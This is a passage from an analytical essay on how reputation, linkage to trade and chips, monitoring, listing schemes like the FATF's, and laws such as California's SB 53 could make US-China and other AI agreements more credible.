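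Governments using the channel will need to trust each other when something goes wrong. The researcher Christopher LaRoche imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, and asks how one government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. A message saying that it was an accident helps only if the other side believes it. A government that had previously hidden an incident, or reported it months late, might not be believed.

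Other security contacts between the United States and China have meanwhile continued independently. Military officials from the two countries discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November and unsafe encounters at sea and in the air later that month. They have still not finalised a memorandum on preventing accidents. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) attributes the slow progress to differing views within the American administration, not to anything China has done on AI.

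All this is only weak evidence that governments escape punishment for breaking AI promises, because they have made few that they could clearly break. Suppose that partners visibly penalise one in four clear breaches. The chance of seeing no penalty after 20 breaches would be only 0.3%, so seeing none would be strong evidence against the theory that partners penalise breaches this often. After two breaches the chance would be 56%, and it is hard to name even two. Penalties may also be invisible from outside, such as when an intelligence agency quietly decides to share less.

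### Tariffs and AI in the same package

At their September summit, which also covered AI, Trump and Xi extended their tariff truce by two months and said they would keep working to reduce tariffs on roughly $30 billion of goods, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who have led the trade negotiations, also led the first round of AI talks.

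The two governments could easily trade a concession in one field for one in the other, but that doesn't show that they did. Neither has said that the tariff cuts depend on the other's conduct on AI. Most of the cuts are for goods such as farm products and holiday decorations, which the negotiators chose because they are not sensitive. To enforce AI promises with tariffs, they would have needed to choose goods that someone would badly miss.

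Events in November gave China a reason to link the fields. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese companies had been renting in data centres abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that such rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. China's Commerce Ministry said the rules violated understandings between the two presidents and warned of countermeasures.

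China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was about to expire. China could have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse, hurting American chip and weapons makers without announcing anything new. Instead, on 24 November, it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). A Chinese airline subsidiary then agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets, which helped meet a pledge from the May summit.

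China accused the United States of breaking its word about AI hardware but left trade in other goods alone. However, the alleged breach was of a trade truce, not of a promise about AI safety. China's restraint also doesn't prove that it still trusts the United States. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* suggests that Xi wants calm relations before a leadership congress in 2027, and that Beijing is waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rules.

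Soon afterwards, on 25 November, the United States announced plans for tariffs on several major trading partners, including 20% on China, and gave excess manufacturing capacity as the reason. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) had already named several threats to relations between the two countries, none of them a broken AI promise: the chip restrictions, the unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington.

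There is a good argument for keeping chip exports in separate talks. At Geneva in 2024, Chinese officials used a meeting about AI risks to object to American technology restrictions. Chips affect which country leads in AI, so neither side will concede much on them, and making safety talks depend on a chip settlement might delay them for years. The events of November support this argument, since the chip dispute did not prevent Trump and Xi from discussing human control of AI three days later.

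Keeping AI commitments separate from other ties also weakens the incentive to comply. It makes V small in the earlier inequality, because a government that breaks an AI promise then risks losing only further talks about AI. China might care much more about its record on reporting incidents if its access to chips depended on that record.

Governments sometimes link AI to trade, but in the clearest public examples, trade disputes have affected cooperation on AI, rather than records on AI commitments affecting trade. In September 2025 the United States and the United Kingdom signed a technology deal that included joint work by their government AI institutes. Three months later, Washington suspended the deal because it was dissatisfied with British concessions on trade, including on food standards and a tax on digital services. Nobody claimed that Britain had broken a promise about AI.

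In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or regulations he considered unfair to American companies. A government that promised to regulate AI strictly could therefore face a trade penalty for keeping that promise, much as Anthropic lost military business for keeping its restrictions.

### Chips for the Gulf

The strongest example of such a link is American chip sales to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The US government has made these sales depend partly on how the buyers handle the technology.

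G42, the leading AI company in Abu Dhabi, had close business ties with China, including with the equipment maker Huawei. American officials and members of Congress worried that it might pass advanced technology to China. G42 said it would remove Chinese equipment, and it sold its stakes in Chinese companies. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, backed by an agreement on security assurances that the US and UAE governments supported. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department let G42 and the Saudi company Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips if they met strict security and reporting requirements.

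The US restrictions look more like a concern about reliability than like coercion under Downs and Jones's test. The United States restricted the chips because it feared they would be diverted to China, rather than choosing whatever restriction would hurt the Emirates most. The buyer's past conduct affected the terms, and the buyer got better terms by changing its conduct.

But the example hardly shows an effect crossing from one field to another, because the promise concerns the security of chips and the reward is chips. The conditions also apply before the sales. A stronger test of the theory would come if a Gulf company broke its assurances, but no public case shows what Washington would do then.

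The Emirates may have obtained chips because of money and alliances rather than its assurances. It has promised enormous investments in the United States and cooperates closely with the US military. A smaller country that offered the same assurances might get far fewer chips, and China probably could not get any, whatever it promised.

An earlier American rule shows how governments can consider both alliances and conduct when they restrict chip sales. In January 2025 the Biden administration placed 18 close partners, such as Japan and Germany, in a top group with almost unlimited access to chips. Most other countries, including the Emirates, faced limits, although companies there could buy more if they met security standards. A country's group depended mainly on its relationship with Washington, and a company's record mattered only within the limits set for that group. The Trump administration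 scrapped the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

### A seat among the safety institutes

Several governments have set up institutes to study the risks of advanced AI. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union said they intended to link this work. The international network that followed had ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They first met in San Francisco in November 2024 and have since tested models together to see whether different institutes get the same results from the same tests.

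Membership lets a government with a small institute learn testing methods from larger ones, and the British and American institutes have had access to some companies' models before release. If governments' records on AI commitments affected scientific ties, we might expect a government to lose membership after breaking its commitments or gain it by keeping them.

The network formed without China, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration and had not been accused of breaking it. China's absence is easier to explain by rivalry and fear of sharing sensitive methods than by its record on commitments. Testers who study whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon learn things they would not want a military competitor to know.

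In February 2025 the United States refused to sign the statement of the Paris AI summit, which about 60 countries supported. In June it renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the Commerce Secretary said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The United States still belonged to the international network of AI safety institutes when the members met that December, while China, which had signed the Paris statement, did not.

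Signing a vague statement reveals little about reliability, so the network had no strong reason to reward China for it. But the American example suggests that a powerful country can keep its place even after a sharp change of policy. Most of the leading developers are American, so the other institutes would have lost more than the United States by excluding it. This fits Brewster's objection to Guzman that shutting out a violator can defeat the purpose of the agreement.

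The network even moved in the American direction when its members dropped "safety" from its name at the December 2025 meeting, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Some members may have changed their own priorities, as the British had when they renamed their institute that February. Whatever their reasons, the partners adjusted to the change in American policy and did not penalise it.

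### Who gets the blame for a reversal?

The United States broke no promise by refusing to sign the Paris statement. The United Kingdom also refused, complaining that the statement lacked practical clarity and did not adequately address national security. By refusing, a country shows other governments what it is unwilling to promise, which may make its later promises more credible.

The US reversal of its domestic policy is a better test. In October 2023 Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government, and in January 2025 Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The order was a domestic rule, so other countries had no right to insist that the US keep it. But they may have relied on it, since the US government they dealt with at the Bletchley and Seoul summits seemed committed to testing.

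Trump's revocation of the order did little visible damage to US ties with other countries. Nine months later, in October 2025, Japan and South Korea each signed a technology deal with the United States that covered AI. Both rely on American protection and were negotiating over tariffs at the time, so they would have had good reasons to sign even if they trusted Washington's AI policy less than before.

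Goldfien, Joseph and McManus (2023) argue in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* that what a leader does at home can affect what foreign governments expect of that leader. The effect should be larger when the domestic choice has downsides similar to those of an international crisis, and when the domestic issue is prominent compared with foreign policy. They tested this with experiments in which people compared imaginary leaders who differed in several ways at once. Many domestic choices changed people's expectations, and there was some evidence that a few mattered as much as having fought in an earlier international crisis.

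Research on how leaders behave in a crisis probably also applies to whether they keep agreements. A president who won't make American companies test their models at home would face much the same lobbying, and the same fear of falling behind, if a treaty required the tests. Other governments can therefore learn from Trump's domestic record how he is likely to treat an AI agreement. At the summit in Shenzhen, for example, he said he opposed "globalist regulation" and anything that would stifle the technology.

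The study also suggests that they would attach this reputation to Trump personally. Chinese observers often talk this way. After the Shenzhen meeting, Wu Xinbo, a professor at Fudan University, said that the Republicans' losses in the midterm elections had not changed Trump's basic approach to China. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, said of the chip rules that different American agencies have "different practices". If Beijing really sees the rules as the work of one department, it can doubt that department without doubting the president.

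China may be blaming an agency partly for diplomatic reasons, since accusing Trump of breaking his word might end the tariff truce. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that Trump praised his "very special relationship" with Xi, which both men have an interest in protecting.

Even when other governments blame a president for a reversal, the state's reputation suffers too. Suppose they think that an American AI promise lasts only while a party that supports it holds the White House, and that either party has an even chance of winning each election. The promise then has a 50% chance of surviving the next election and a 25% chance of surviving the next two. They might believe the current president is sincere and still refuse an agreement that takes ten years to produce benefits. Each reversal by either party strengthens this belief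 about American promises in general.

Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, seemed to have this problem in mind in September. He said the emphasis on working-level and military contacts suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" than personal diplomacy between two leaders.

Obama, Biden and Trump each made digital or AI promises to China, and each could say that he was not responsible for his predecessor's. Xi made all of China's promises, beginning with the one on hacking in 2015. If reputations belong mainly to leaders, Xi has the longest record and is the least able to blame a predecessor for it.

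## How could AI agreements be written so that reputation counts for more?

The text of an agreement can change most of the quantities in the compliance condition: the chance that partners learn of a breach (p), how soon they learn, the value of the cooperation that depends on their trust (V), and how far a breach lowers that trust (b0 − b1). The agreement can also include a penalty, which reduces g, the net gain from cheating, even if nobody trusts the offender less.

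### Dates, monitoring and publication

A deadline makes a breach easy to recognise. The Accord's signatories, for example, have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026. A deadline can also make the loss from a breach come sooner. The company in the worked example loses about 21 if partners start to trust it less the year after the breach. If they take another three years to find out, the same loss is equivalent to only about 15 today, and a president with two years left in office could ignore it. Frequent reporting duties should therefore have the most effect on leaders who expect to leave soon.

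Companies might put their effort into whatever has a deadline, so a developer could publish every report on time while its tests got worse.

An independent monitor makes it more likely that someone finds a breach, but p, the chance that partners find out, rises only if the findings reach them. Suppose an auditor catches 80% of breaches and partners learn of half of those. Then p is 0.4, and the company breaks its promise for a gain of 10. If the auditor published every finding, p would be 0.8 and the company would keep the promise. The Accord provides for audits but not for publishing the findings.

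Developers can reasonably object that published findings might help thieves or rivals. An agreement could address this by having auditors publish whether a developer met each duty while keeping the evidence confidential. Outsiders would then have to trust the auditors' verdicts, so it would matter more who chooses and pays the auditors. The signatories could pay the auditors through a common fund and let a third party assign them.

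### Who decides what the words mean?

Agreeing on a body to settle disputes over what a promise means mainly affects b0 − b1. In the earlier example of a vague promise, observers judged a company's conduct correctly only about 61% of the time. Suppose a panel reviews every company, publishes its rulings and is right 90% of the time. A ruling against a company would then lower observers' belief that it is reliable from 0.60 to about 0.30, whereas an accusation without a panel lowered it only to 0.55. If we also count the trust a company gains when the panel clears it, the company would lose about 15 by breaking the promise, compared with about 1 without a panel.

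The panel would have to work quickly, because a ruling that took a year might concern a model no longer in use. Powerful members can also disable such a body. The United States blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body until, in December 2019, it had too few judges to hear new appeals.

### How banks react to the FATF's lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, combines monitoring, publication and a fairly clear threshold for failure. Its standards on money laundering and terrorist financing are not legally binding, and it has no sanctions of its own (Zerden, *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*, 2022). Its assessors grade each country's laws and how well they work. A country with enough failing grades gets time to improve, and goes on a public list if it makes too little progress. Most listed countries are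 on the "grey list", whose members have promised to fix their problems (FATF, *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring*, 2026).

The political scientist Julia Morse argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that banks enforce the FATF's standards. Regulators punish banks that fail to screen risky customers. Standard Chartered, for example, had to pay $1.1 billion over money laundering and sanctions breaches. Banks therefore need to know which countries are risky, and the FATF's list is a simple way to find out. They check payments involving listed countries more closely, or stop dealing with banks there. The banks in listed countries then press their own governments to change the law.

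In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, Morse said that fewer than 10 countries had laws against terrorist financing in 2001. About 20 had strong laws in 2009, and more than 100 had them about six years later. The FATF began its current listing process in 2010, so the timing fits her argument, but governments were also under other pressure to pass these laws.

The evidence that banks withdraw money is more disputed. Morse estimated that listing reduced cross-border bank liabilities, which are mainly deposits and debt securities, by about 14%. In *FATF blacklists don’t work the way you think they do*, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020) found that her model included only 10 of the 47 listed countries because data were missing for the others. The effect disappeared when they included all 47, but they had to drop Morse's control variables to include them. In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, Lagarda and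 Verastegui (2026) tried to separate the effect of the announcement from adjustments that banks had already made during the evaluation.

| Study | What it measured | Effect of listing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Morse | Cross-border bank liabilities, 2010–2015, 10 listed countries | About 14% lower |
| Case-Ruchala and Nance | The same liabilities, all 47 listed countries | Not distinguishable from zero |
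| Case-Ruchala and Nance | Cross-border portfolio investment | Not distinguishable from zero |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | Banking and capital inflows around grey-listing | Lower by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

According to Lagarda and Verastegui, Matthew Collin and colleagues had earlier found that grey-listed countries received 7–10% fewer international payments. Together, these results suggest that listing does some financial damage, but probably less than Morse's first estimate implied. Banks also get information from other sources, including companies that sell risk profiles of individual customers.

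Listing can still change a government's behaviour if its leaders expect it to do more damage than it would. South Koreans in the earlier survey experiment similarly overestimated the loss of trust. But passing new laws does not necessarily reduce crime, and Zerden notes that Morse did not examine whether the FATF's rules reduce money laundering or terrorist financing. An AI list could likewise lead every developer to publish a safety framework without making any model safer.

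Lagarda and Verastegui also report that countries regain only 40–70% of the lost inflows after they leave the list. Lasting damage deters a first breach, but it gives a country that is already on the list less reason to reform. An AI agreement would need a quick, public way for companies that fix their problems to regain their standing.

The FATF's lists are less political than their critics claim. Morse found at least 18 official American allies among the listed countries, and grading every country against the same published criteria presumably made it harder for members to protect their allies. The members do decide behind closed doors, however, and supporters of India and Pakistan have argued bitterly over the results, according to RUSI's *Financial Crime Country Lists in a Fragmenting World Order*.

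Powerful countries have less to fear from being listed. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the FATF excluded it from leadership roles but had not expelled it as of that September. Lagarda and Verastegui found that grey-listing reduced inflows mainly in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital. A similar list for an AI agreement might therefore influence a Gulf state that wants American chips, but would have much less effect on the United States or China.

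An AI list would also need readers with a reason to act on it. Banks watch the FATF's list because their regulators may fine them for ignoring it. A hospital choosing an AI model usually faces no penalty for ignoring the developer's broken promises. Regulators could require hospitals, banks and insurers to make extra checks before they buy from a developer that has failed an audit. That would raise V, because more of the developer's business would depend on its record.

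However, buyers might overreact. Just Security reports that grey-listing often leads the World Bank and commercial lenders to treat a whole country as high-risk, and so to slow or stop payments to people who have done nothing wrong. Similarly, a hospital might avoid every small AI developer after one of them failed an audit.

### Trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol

Stricter terms may deter companies or governments from signing. Suppose in the worked example that all 60 reliable companies would sign a precise, audited agreement, but only 10 of the 40 unreliable ones would. Signing would be good evidence of reliability, since 86% of signatories would be reliable. But the other 30 companies would have promised nothing, and they include many of the developers that most need restraining.

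The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, made it costly to stay out by restricting trade with non-members. The original text, in UNEP's *Article 4*, required members to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty's entry into force. From 1993 it also barred developing-country members from exporting them to non-members. Later amendments, included in UNEP's current text, extended the import ban to more chemicals. The parties could exempt non-members that obeyed the rules, and they considered Colombia's case under this provision, as listed among the related decisions in UNEP's *Decision IV/17C*.

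These restrictions didn't depend on reputation. A non-member had broken no promise, and members had to refuse its chemicals even if they trusted its government completely. The treaty set the consequence, so nobody had to judge a country's reliability from its conduct. The restrictions influenced the decision to join, whereas a reputation for compliance affects what happens after an actor has made a promise. The parties used a separate procedure for members that broke the rules, with responses ranging from offering help to suspending some of their rights under the treaty.

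The design also avoids Brewster's objection to excluding violators from climate agreements. Refusing to buy ozone-damaging chemicals from a non-member did not harm the ozone layer and may have helped protect it.

Every country in the United Nations eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. The trade restrictions were not the only reason, because the treaty also helped poorer countries pay for compliance, and chemical companies developed substitutes. Trade was also comparatively easy to monitor. Members had to license imports and exports and report on controlled chemicals, according to the WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer*.

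Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI. The United States already ties some chip sales in the Gulf to security assurances, and the countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment could agree not to supply governments that stay outside an AI agreement. This would put pressure on most countries but little on the United States, which no coalition could realistically cut off. China would respond by making more of its own chips.

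Such a link could also turn a disagreement about a safety test into a trade dispute. The risk is probably smaller if the agreement states the penalty in advance and ties it to the subject of the broken promise. For example, a government that hid an AI incident might lose access to joint testing for a year, while soybean tariffs stayed the same.

Penalties can also make reputation less informative. Suppose a penalty reduces the share of unreliable companies that break a clear promise from 50% to 20%, while reliable companies still break it 5% of the time by accident. A breach then lowers observers' belief that a company is reliable from 0.60 to only 0.27, rather than 0.13, and the reputational loss falls from about 21 to 15. The penalty may still be worth having, but part of its deterrent effect only replaces deterrence that reputation would have provided.

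### Turning a company's framework into a legal duty

In California, a large frontier developer can face a civil penalty for failing to comply with its own safety framework, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The law, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026 and requires these developers to write, publish and follow a framework and to review it at least once a year, according to Morrison Foerster (2025), a law firm.

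Before the law existed, a company that ignored its framework mostly risked criticism. The state's attorney general can now sue such a company, which would make an official finding of a breach more likely. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Both provisions raise p. A court's judgment should also lower trust more than a campaign group's accusation does.

The fine is unlikely to worry a leading developer. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a later analysis for the California Legislature. If the gain of 10 in the worked example is in billions of dollars, one such fine would reduce it by 0.01%. The law firm Steptoe says that violators also risk losing goodwill among people who use AI, but that depends on the public learning what happened. From 2027, California will publish yearly reports on critical safety incidents, using anonymised, combined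 information. A reader might trust the whole industry less, but couldn't tell which company to avoid. Legislators also dropped a requirement to publish risk assessments for models that developers use internally, and the state will instead receive summaries in confidence.

The European Union's AI Act carries much larger penalties. A developer that signs the Act's code of practice for general-purpose AI agrees to write and implement a safety framework. The European Commission can fine developers that violate their duties under the Act up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but the Act's duties also apply to developers that don't sign.

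Both laws may encourage vague promises. Suppose a developer thinks it has a 10% chance of accidentally breaking a precise promise. California's maximum fine for one violation would add only $100,000 to its expected costs. A fine of 3% of a $50 billion turnover would be $1.5 billion, which would add $150 million. A company facing that risk has good reason to replace "we will test every new model before release" with "we will test models as appropriate".

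Legislators can reduce this temptation by requiring a minimum of detail, such as named tests, numerical thresholds and dates. California prescribes the subjects a framework must cover but lets the developer choose its own thresholds, and a cautious lawyer would probably advise choosing high ones.

Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the legal document. Anthropic published a separate framework for the California law in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, so breaking that policy would not necessarily break the law.

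SB 53 also lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A notice period would be stronger. If a developer had to follow its old framework for a year after announcing a change, it couldn't drop a promise just as the promise was about to become burdensome. Developers might object that new research can make an old safeguard pointless. To address this, an outside body could approve urgent changes, and changes that made the framework stricter could take effect at once.

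### What proposals for AI treaties would do

Several researchers have proposed going further than any existing AI agreement. In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues suggested an international organisation that would certify whether each country regulates civilian AI to a common standard. Other countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains used AI from an uncertified country, and could stop selling it specialised chips. The plan draws on the FATF's model and adds trade restrictions like those in the Montreal Protocol.

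This would give smaller countries a strong reason to regulate their developers. But Europe and Japan would be very unlikely to stop buying American goods made with AI if the United States failed its review. Knowing this, reviewers might hesitate to fail the United States. If they passed it when it should have failed, other governments would learn less from the certificates given to every other country too.

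The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a stricter draft agreement in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and verifies the limits by tracking AI chips and their use. The institute made verification central because it assumes that the parties don't trust each other. The draft also provides for action against any state, member or not, that tries to build superintelligence. This design is sensible because the prize is large enough to outweigh any loss of reputation, but governments would have to accept very intrusive monitoring.

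Other proposals are less specific about consequences. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and organisations called for international "red lines" on AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Their short statement did not say what should happen to a government that crossed one. As of early December 2026, no such agreement is in sight.

The US-China incident channel is a more modest place to start. The two governments could settle the reporting rules that a state-linked Chinese account called for. They could agree, for instance, to report within three days any AI system that breaks into the other's infrastructure, and have a joint panel decide whether an incident qualified. If one government reported late, the other could stop sharing its own test results for a fixed period. Because this penalty is reciprocal, it needs no third country strong enough to discipline either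 of them. However, a government can report only what its companies tell it, and they may be as slow as OpenAI was with Australia.
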